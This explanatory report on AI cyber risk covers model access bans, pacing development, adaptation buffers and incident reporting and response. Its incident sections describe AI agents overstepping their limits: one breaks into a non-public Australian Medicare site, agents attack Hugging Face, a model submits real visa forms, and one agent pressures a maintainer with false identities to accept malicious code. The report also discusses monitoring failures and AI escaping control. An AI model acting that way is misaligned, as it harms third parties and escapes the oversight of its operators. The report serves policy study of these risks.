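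The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department can reimpose the limits if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed its public release until 9 July.

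A government can therefore stop people from using a closed model almost immediately, but not an open-weight model they have already downloaded. The June ban also cut off users who had done nothing wrong for 19 days, and defenders lost Mythos 5. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. If other countries respond to such bans by building or adopting models that Washington can't switch off, each ban will make the next one less effective.

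### Slowing development itself

Limits on access don't stop a company from building increasingly capable models in private. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worry that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, so that each generation quickly builds a better one.

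*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published in November, is more specific. It proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

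IFP, an American think tank, found that "pacing" in the July letter could mean many different policies. IFP's own version resembles the hospital's plan with triggers. Experts would decide beforehand which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks. A company that crossed one of those thresholds would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as safety research or spreading the benefits of existing models. AI could still improve faster under this plan than it does today.

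Nobody has yet tried any of this. A country that slowed down alone might fall behind, so the countries involved would need ways to check on each other. IFP recommends developing these methods now, along with other preparations that would be useful even if research never becomes fully automated.

### The adaptation buffer

Most of these measures only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time this gives an adaptation buffer. It begins when a capability first appears in a frontier model and ends when it is widely available. In between, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

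Toner thinks every such buffer will end because matching any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper, even though the best model costs more to train each year. A government can monitor the most advanced models by watching a few enormous data centres, but to keep one particular ability from every terrorist, it has to watch more people with smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large plot of land.

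A buffer can be longer if developers delay publishing capable models, or if good forecasts let people start preparing sooner. But length is not enough, as a simple formula shows:

share of systems protected = share protected per month × (months of buffer − months before work starts)

Suppose a buffer lasts eight months and defenders protect 5% of vulnerable systems each month. If they start at once, they will have protected 40% when the buffer ends. Four more months would raise this to 60%. Doubling their pace instead would raise it to 80% without lengthening the buffer. If defenders waited six months to start, they would protect only 10%. These numbers are invented, and real progress would slow as defenders reached the most neglected systems.

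Toner acknowledges that adaptation might not work. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Several dangers might also arrive at once. Toner is even less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with such a threat.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

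The length of the buffer for hacking depends heavily on open-weight models, since attackers can use them without supervision. Estimates of their lag vary widely:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of three months on its general index of ability.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. The lag was four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones.
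- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months.

Results on public and private tests probably differ because developers can prepare, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. If so, the private tests are the better guide to what a model can do with a new problem. On hacking, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind.

Later open models have improved. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a test from summer 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the browser test that Mythos Preview had done well on. NIST, the US standards agency, gave Kimi K3 a score of 32% on that test.

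Kimi K3's hacking scores were weak compared with its general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a possible reason. An American official had accused Moonshot of "distilling" Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block answers about advanced hacking, so a model trained that way would have had few examples of these to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model can also delay the spread of its most dangerous skills to open models.

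An average lag can still mislead, because the lag differs by capability. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That skill is therefore no longer limited to closed models. By early December, however, AISI had reported only closed models taking over its hardened network. In June, Anthropic estimated that models like Mythos Preview could be widely available within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Defenders should probably plan for the earlier date, since they lose less by finishing too soon than by finishing too late.

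### Restriction or resilience?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They argue that limiting the spread of AI is hard to enforce, concentrates power in the few companies and agencies that keep access, and leaves society fragile if the limits fail. They would put more defences close to the harm. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see how many people received the email and where its links lead.

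Events in 2026 support much of this argument. The June ban inconvenienced everyone, even though weaker models could reportedly do the same things, and open-weight models kept improving. But defenders are also slow to adopt AI, and they usually take up new tools later than criminals do. Resilience would be much easier to achieve if both sides adopted AI equally slowly.

Supporters of pacing argue that new defences need money, testing and trained staff, which take time to arrange even when the need is urgent. They also worry that defence may always be slower than attack against some dangers, such as an engineered virus that spreads before anyone can make a vaccine. IFP notes that if AI research becomes automated, jumps in ability as large as the one with Mythos could come every week or even every day. Each buffer would then be too short to prepare defences. A limited slowdown could do less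 harm than a disaster, or than the hasty bans that a frightened public might demand after one.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. There is a serious argument behind the accusation. It is easier for a large company than for a new competitor to pay evaluators and lawyers and to wait three months, and an agency with the power to block models can also use it to favour particular companies. Support from other AI companies doesn't answer this argument, since they are already established too.

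Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the accusation so well. The waiting period would apply to companies with the strongest models, giving their competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's June proposal also covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Those limits would spare most new companies, though perhaps not one that was about to become a serious rival. The suspicion is a good reason to examine details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether a company can appeal, but a rule that benefits a company can also protect the public.

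Many people hold positions between the two sides. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a "crucial complement" to limits on what models can do. Toner opposes trying to stop dangerous abilities from ever spreading but supports delaying their spread by a year or so. She has found that many advocates of "nonproliferation", when pressed, say they want no more than that.

### Facts that would decide the dispute

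Much of the disagreement is about how much a delay achieves, which people could measure. Suppose attacks using a new ability would cost £100 million if nobody had prepared, and the loss falls in proportion to the share of systems protected. If defenders protect 5% of systems a month, each month of delay saves £5 million. If they protect only 0.5%, it saves £500,000. A delay that costs honest users £2 million a month is therefore worthwhile only in the first case. Glasswing's partners, who repair their own products, may be closer to that case. The record of open-source software looks more like the second, and paying people to check and repair that code would probably help more than extending the delay.

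The value of a delay also depends on whether anyone can control its length. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in six months, restricting American models for longer than that will burden their users without stopping attackers. Moonshot's decision to remove attack material suggests that some open-weight developers will accept a small loss of ability for safety. Nobody yet knows whether they would accept a large loss or delay a release.

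Researchers need to know whether faster vaccines and better disease monitoring can work before an engineered virus has spread. If these defenses can't, the case for restricting AI's biological capabilities is much stronger than the case for restricting its hacking capabilities, since a hacking victim can often restore the damaged system from a backup. Restricting biological capabilities would also hinder honest users less than restricting hacking capabilities would.

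The case for slowing development depends most on whether automated research is making AI improve faster. IFP found conflicting evidence. Anthropic's tests suggested that AI began improving faster with the Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

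## How would a warning be passed on and a serious incident handled?

An adaptation buffer helps defenders only if someone tells them what is coming. Victims also need to learn of an attack before they can limit it. Most channels for these warnings are new, many are voluntary, and they can be slow. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and both the company and the government caused some of the delay.

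### From a training run to the prime minister's office

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It did not intend to release the model. According to IT-Online, the agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in different communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance system. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

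Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | OpenAI's limits on the agent, and its monitoring |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test and training runs | Detection, which took up to 54 days |
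| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | Notification, which took at least 29 more days and used a channel unsuited to emergencies |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email about 36 hours after it arrived | Intake, because they checked the inbox once a day |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, after a weekend | Validation, which took four days |
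| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | Escalation within the government |

OpenAI was therefore responsible for about 83 of the 92 days. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 29 days after the company recorded the breach. The earlier 54 days were due to a failure of monitoring, and OpenAI might not have looked at those runs if its agents had not attacked Hugging Face in July. The government's nine days did little harm because the agent had finished its task long before. They could have been the most harmful part of the delay if an intruder had still been active.

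The first notice was also incomplete. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but on 28 September it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. First reports of an incident are often wrong in this way, so a good channel has to carry corrections as well as warnings.

### Two accounts of the delay

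CBS News' *Australia says rogue OpenAI model hacked into its healthcare system* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's delay. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for government services, admitted that the agency could have managed its inbox better. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the inbox tended to receive hoaxes.

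The warning was also slow to spread inside OpenAI. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not yet heard about it, although others in the company had. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon saying that staff "were trying to come up with a standard to apply". OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would support a legal duty to disclose such breaches.

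OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response to it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It now gives agents in these research environments stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access, and believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the breach. It also paused training and testing of its most capable models with tools. Kwon said the company would in future notify affected organisations immediately, having learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

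Services Australia has also been slow to report breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 cases, or 71%, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. OpenAI's 29 days look less unusual by comparison, but are no easier to defend.

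The government ordered a rapid review, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds, escalation and the duties of AI companies. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the one on reporting as advising the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date. This is weaker than the account in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which reported that Australia would make immediate reporting mandatory. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell what the review concluded about the government's own nine days.

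### Warning people about a new ability

A developer may learn that its model can do something dangerous months before anything goes wrong and there is an incident to report. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how the developer could pass on a warning. The proposal borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

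Under the proposal, "finders", such as developers and independent researchers, would send evidence of a dangerous ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. Finders could also report abilities that would help defenders.

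Suppose a laboratory finds that its unreleased model is good at attacking the controllers that run water pumps. The laboratory sends its test results to the coordinator, who asks government testers to repeat the tests and asks other laboratories whether their models can do the same. The coordinator then tells the makers of the controllers which products are at risk, without sending them the attack itself. The makers start repairs while the model is still private, so defenders begin using the adaptation buffer earlier.

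Reporting an AI capability is harder than reporting a software flaw, because one company can usually fix its own software but nobody can remove a capability that rival laboratories will soon have too. The coordinator must therefore know which of thousands of organisations to warn and have something useful to tell them. The proposal recommends that Congress appoint the coordinator and clarify the law on reporting, and that agencies and companies agree on common terms for describing what a model can do.

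The United States has since built part of this. The executive order of June 2026 lets developers show the government a model before they release it to others, but the arrangement is voluntary and covers only hacking. A developer whose model was unusually good at designing biological viruses would need another way to warn the government.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The June order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for flaws that AI finds in software. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that companies don't duplicate each other's work, check that the flaws are real, decide which ones need fixing first, and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of essential services take part voluntarily.

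October's PHP2Shell emergency shows why such a clearinghouse could be useful. Several teams worked on the same problem separately, useless reports overwhelmed PHP's few developers, and one company released its fix too early. A clearinghouse could have lent the developers staff and arranged a common release time. But it could also have made a leak more likely by telling more people about the vulnerability.

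It is unclear how much of this work the clearinghouse is doing six months after the order. Its success will depend more on whether it can pay people to check and repair flaws than on how many it collects, since Project Glasswing found flaws far faster than volunteers could fix them.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. If the 72-hour limit had applied to the Australian breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, nearly four weeks before it did.

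But the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under California's law, a loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents injured nobody. The less serious Australian breach would probably not have qualified either.

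The federal government has no general reporting law, but it took a firmer tone in October. The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to do so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model told to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real one on a State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

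In voluntary guidance published on 16 October, three US agencies agreed on a name for these events. They defined a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits of its task or of human oversight without an operator or attacker telling it to. The definition covers both the visa forms and the attack on Hugging Face, and it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

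The European Union has compulsory reporting, and OpenAI notified EU officials of the Hugging Face attack. GovAI objects that the rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards, so the public depends on what the company lets outsiders see. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) also criticise draft guidelines under the EU's AI Act for assuming that one system causes one event. They point to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to each other and wiped out nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a form with space for one faulty system would not have recorded how they influenced each other.

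Laws aimed at large developers also miss much of what happens with open-weight models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The maker of such a model has no records of what people do with it, so victims, hosting companies and independent researchers would have to report the incident instead.

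### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In July 2026, AISI gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. AISI published it within weeks, whereas a company in the same position might have seen no reason to tell anyone.

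A plane crash in 1974 showed the value of such reports. On 1 December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The pilots had misunderstood what an air traffic clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

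The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send in about 100,000 reports a year. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns, and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem.

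People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Protection from penalties gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong height, the FAA has a 5% chance of noticing, and the penalty is a 30-day suspension. A pilot who stays silent faces an expected suspension of 1.5 days (0.05 × 30). Without protection, a pilot who reported the mistake would be suspended for the full 30 days, so most would keep quiet. With protection, reporting leads to no suspension and also removes the 5% risk of one.

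AI companies could use a similar arrangement, but confidentiality would be harder to achieve. Hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft, so removing the name from a report makes the sender fairly hard to identify. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a rival could often guess which one had sent a report. The arrangement would therefore have to rely more on limited immunity to encourage reports.

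### Liability, secrecy and overload

A company that reports an incident provides evidence to regulators, prosecutors and anyone who wants to sue. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the Australian police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. A cautious lawyer could conclude that not reporting helps a company avoid investigation. The same article says Australia is likely to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time.

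Such protection should be narrow, or companies could use a prompt report to excuse recklessness. A law could waive the fine for an honest mistake but still let victims claim compensation, and withdraw the waiver if a company keeps making the same mistake. It could also punish hiding an incident more heavily than the incident itself. If companies expect to be caught only 5% of the time, the fine for hiding an incident has to be more than twenty times the cost of reporting it to make hiding more expensive on average.

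Secrecy is a better reason to delay a public report than to delay a warning to the victim, because a public report may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's reporting framework, which it published six days after emailing Services Australia, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware. But the website's owner needs to know at once, because only the owner can fix the flaw. The company can tell the victim within hours, a government coordinator within a day or so, and the public after the repair.

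The hardest objection to answer may be that reports would overwhelm the people who receive them. Those people are already busy. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that Australia's cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings of possibly malicious activity in a year, 80% more than the year before. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs. If one run in a million broke a rule, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them trivial.

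Governments could handle urgent warnings and near misses separately. Because there are so few frontier developers, each could have a direct telephone line to a duty officer who knows how to verify the caller. That would have kept OpenAI's warning out of an inbox full of hoaxes. Near misses can go into a database in a standard format, where analysts look for patterns without having to answer each report the same day.

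### Who takes charge in the United States

Once a warning arrives, officials have to decide how serious it is. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, by Matthews in Newsweek, describes the six-level scale the US government uses to grade cyber incidents. Level zero, or white, is an unconfirmed or insignificant event. Green incidents are unlikely to have wider consequences, yellow ones could have them, and orange ones are expected to have a measurable effect on public safety, national security or the economy. Red means severe consequences. Level five, or black, is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

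Under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, the FBI investigates and counters the threat, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives technical help to victims, and intelligence officials gather information about who is responsible. In a major incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the agencies together. CISA published a revised draft of the plan in December 2024, and public consultation closed in February 2025. Newsweek still described the revision as a draft in November 2026, so the agencies have been working from the 2016 plan.

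The scale and the plan fit human attackers better than AI agents. Officials grade an incident partly by what the attacker seems to intend, such as theft or destruction, but the agents at Hugging Face were searching for clues about a test score. The plan divides the work between the victim and the government, but for a stray agent the most useful participant may be the developer, which alone can read the agent's records and switch it off. An incident involving many agents can also rise from yellow to red on the scale before officials meet.

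In a 2024 paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues had already found gaps in the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. They examined three scenarios: an AI system escaping human control, foreign theft of a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, argued that managing these risks would support American leadership in AI. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild version of Wasil's first scenario, and the company discovered it rather than the government.

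Britain has started to address the problem more directly. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that these could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are set up to handle. Ministers will also consider how companies should report near misses, possibly through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The government has not yet published a procedure for either.

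### What exercises have tested

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours talking through their response to an invented attack involving an AI system, focusing on how they would share information. A second exercise followed that autumn, and CISA used the lessons to write a guide to voluntary information-sharing, published in January 2025. Neither exercise could show how fast people would respond to a real incident at night with their email down.

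An exercise does little good unless someone has the money and authority to fix the problems it reveals. In 2019, American officials practised for an influenza pandemic in a series of simulations called Crimson Contagion. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge and who should supply scarce equipment. Officials recorded these problems in October 2019 but had not fixed them when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

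Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends holding regular exercises and preparing emergency contacts, draft agreements and legal powers before a crisis. Its example of a prepared agreement is a set of rules to phase out a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had a full draft years before other countries were willing to sign, so when political opinion changed in 2016, the countries could adopt it relatively quickly.

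### The first 48 hours of an invented incident

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an unknown program starts creating accounts inside an American company that processes prescriptions for 3,000 pharmacies. It could belong to criminals, a foreign state or an AI developer that has lost track of its agents.

- **Hour 1: disconnect the servers?** The night manager can decide, if the company has already delegated that authority. Otherwise staff have to wake an executive while the intruder keeps working. Disconnecting protects patients' records but stops electronic prescriptions.
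- **Hour 3: rebuild at once or preserve the evidence?** The head of security decides. Wiping the machines is faster, but it destroys the traces that could identify the intruder. CISA has warned that victims often lose evidence in the confusion of the first two days. Copying the disks first costs a few hours.
- **Hour 4: whom to call?** The chief executive decides, with a lawyer's advice. The company needs CISA for technical help and the FBI for the investigation, and should have both numbers on paper.
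- **Hour 6: how will patients get their medicines?** Pharmacists can work from paper prescriptions. State authorities decide whether to relax the rules on emergency supplies.
- **Hour 10: could this be an AI agent?** The intruder is fast, never pauses and keeps trying odd routes. The FBI asks the main developers to search their records for contact with the company. Each developer decides whether to do so voluntarily, since the FBI would generally need a legal order to compel it.
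- **Hour 14: how serious is it?** Federal agencies grade the incident orange because it affects public safety. They can then ask for a coordination group, as can the National Security Council.
- **Hour 20: who stops the agents?** One developer finds a match in a training run. Its managers can halt the run within minutes. If no developer finds a match, the intruder may be using an open-weight model, and the FBI would have to find the computers it runs on and ask a hosting company or a judge to cut them off.
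- **Hour 26: warn other companies?** CISA decides what to publish, and the maker of the software decides when its patch is ready. A detailed warning before the patch would also help attackers.
- **Hour 30: what to tell the public?** The chief executive speaks about the service and federal officials speak about the cause. Both should admit what they don't know. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, warned in Newsweek that criminals exploit outages by telephoning people and pretending to be from their bank, and they could pretend to be from a pharmacy just as easily.
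- **Hour 44: reconnect?** The chief executive decides for the company, but each pharmacy chain can refuse until it has seen proof that the intruder is gone.

The reporting deadlines would hardly affect any of this. If the developer learned of its involvement at hour 20 and the incident met the legal definitions, New York would require a report by hour 92, and California would ordinarily require one by hour 380. Those reports would help regulators learn from the incident, but the pharmacies would need the information within the first day.

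Authority is least settled for the decision at hour 20. A developer can stop its own training run, but if it hesitated, perhaps because the run had cost millions of dollars, it is unclear which official could order it to stop. Chatham House suggests that governments define emergency powers in advance, such as demanding data and imposing temporary restrictions, and specify which events activate them. It would subject these powers to judicial limits and public scrutiny. In June, the government improvised a ban on Fable 5 using export controls and cut off every user for 19 days, which shows why such limits matter. A narrower power, to pause one training run for 24 hours until a judge could review the case, would have been enough for the pharmacies and would have delayed the developer by one day.

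## What protects society whatever form the failure takes?

Most of the measures that protect society from many kinds of failure are familiar, such as tested backups, separated networks and staff who can work without computers. Security specialists have recommended them for decades, but the evidence that they work is patchy, and the organisations that would have to pay for them often receive only a small part of the benefit.

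### From a capability to its consequences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes harm as a chain of five steps. Developers create a capability (development), and it becomes available to various people (diffusion). Someone then uses it in a way that could do harm (use), the attempt succeeds (initial harm), and the success leads to deaths, financial losses or other damage (impact). The use may be accidental, and if a system has escaped control, there may be no user.

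Testing models and limiting access to them affect development and diffusion. The paper is mainly about what society can do afterwards, and it sorts these measures into three groups:

- **Avoidance** makes harmful use more difficult, or makes people expect punishment for it.
- **Defence** makes harmful use less likely to succeed.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after it has succeeded.

Each group reduces one factor in the earlier formula for expected loss. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the share that succeed, and remedy reduces the average loss per success. Halving all three would cut the expected loss to an eighth (½ × ½ × ½), but only if the measures fail independently. For example, an intruder who steals the chief administrator's password may be able to both switch off the alarms and erase the backups.

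### An attack on a hospital

Suppose that a criminal gang uses an AI model to attack a hospital.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can turn a published patch into an exploit | Testing before release |
| Diffusion | Another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model | Delaying publication |
| Use | The gang tells the model to look for hospitals with weak remote logins | Avoidance: take the login page off the open internet, and make arrests more likely |
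| Initial harm | The model gets in and locks the patient records and the pharmacy system | Defence: prompt patching, a second proof of identity, separated networks |
| Impact | Doctors cancel operations, ambulances go elsewhere, and the gang threatens to publish the records | Remedy: paper procedures, offline backups, agreements with nearby hospitals |

The chain also applies to accidents. Suppose the hospital tells its own AI agent to remove duplicate patient records, and the agent starts deleting records that aren't duplicates. The hospital could avoid this by not letting the agent delete anything. As a defence, it could require a person's approval after the first 20 deletions. The remedy is to restore the records from the same backup the hospital would have used after the gang's attack.

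Measures near the end of the chain therefore tend to depend less on the cause. But some harm cannot be undone by then, such as the death of a patient whose operation came too late.

### How the main measures work

Any system reachable from the internet gives attackers another place to look for flaws. A hospital might find that its appointments page, a supplier's maintenance login and a forgotten test site all accept outside connections, although only the first needs to. Switching off the other two protects the hospital even from flaws in them that nobody has found yet. The Five Eyes agencies put this first among the practical steps in their June 2026 statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, ahead of faster patching. They describe their advice as "not new" but "now urgent".

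Separating networks limits how far damage can spread. A hospital can let its X-ray machines send images to the records system but block all connections to them from office laptops. This keeps both a hacker and a malfunctioning AI agent on a laptop from reaching the machines. But the separation tends to weaken over time, because staff open temporary connections for suppliers and forget to close them.

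A backup needs the same kind of separation. In 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped computers across the Danish shipping company Maersk and destroyed almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. A company can deliberately protect a backup by keeping a copy that even its own administrators can't change from the network. It should also keep older copies, since an agent that has been corrupting records for two months will have corrupted last night's backup too. Staff need to practise restoring a whole system and time how long it takes, because a hospital can't wait three weeks to get its pharmacy system back.

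People need another way to work while systems are down. On 13 November 2026, a fault in a communications network affected 17 of America's 22 major air traffic control centres. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could talk to aircraft and track them. This fallback kept the people already in the air safe, but the authorities stopped departures for more than four hours and airlines cancelled about 9,200 flights that day.

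A fallback can fail if it depends on something else that has stopped working. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

Safer programming languages also help. In Google's Android operating system, memory errors fell from 76% of security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as developers wrote more of the new code in languages that check how programs use memory. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding TRACTOR, a project to translate old C code into Rust, which has the memory checks that C lacks. These checks don't prevent other programming mistakes, such as giving the wrong person permission to open a file.

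Using several suppliers helps when one of them fails. On 20 October, a power problem at one London data centre disrupted 38 Google Cloud services. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that this affected British banking apps and court video systems, and Revolut customers' card payments across Europe. If each of two suppliers is down on 1% of days and their failures are unrelated, both will be down on only 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. But if half of each supplier's failures have a shared cause, such as the same power station, both will be down on about 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year. A second supplier also adds costs and new software with flaws.

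### When the defences use AI

Organisations increasingly use AI in their defences, and that AI can also fail. GAO listed 16 policy options in its November assessment, including a "deterministic" fallback for critical security functions. If the AI fails or behaves strangely, the organisation switches to rule-based tools or manual procedures it has already prepared. A deterministic system follows strict rules, so its behaviour is predictable, whereas a generative model may respond differently to the same input. For example, a program could lock any account that receives 50 wrong passwords in a minute. It would miss subtle attacks, but staff would know exactly what it did.

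Another option is to require a person to approve any consequential security action before an AI system takes it. In ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, GAO's Nick Marinos warns that automated systems with inaccurate or incomplete data could make bad decisions that create new vulnerabilities. But waiting for approval gives a fast attacker more time. Bengio and colleagues also note that people tend to trust automated systems too much, so reviewers may approve whatever the system suggests.

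An organisation could let AI immediately take actions that staff can easily reverse, such as disconnecting one laptop, but require approval for anything as serious as shutting down the pharmacy. GAO also lists the stricter option of restricting autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until it is certified.

The table compares the measures and marks the low-regret ones.

| Measure | Intruder | AI agent's mistake | Faulty update or supplier outage | Low-regret? |
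|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Yes | Little | Little | Yes |
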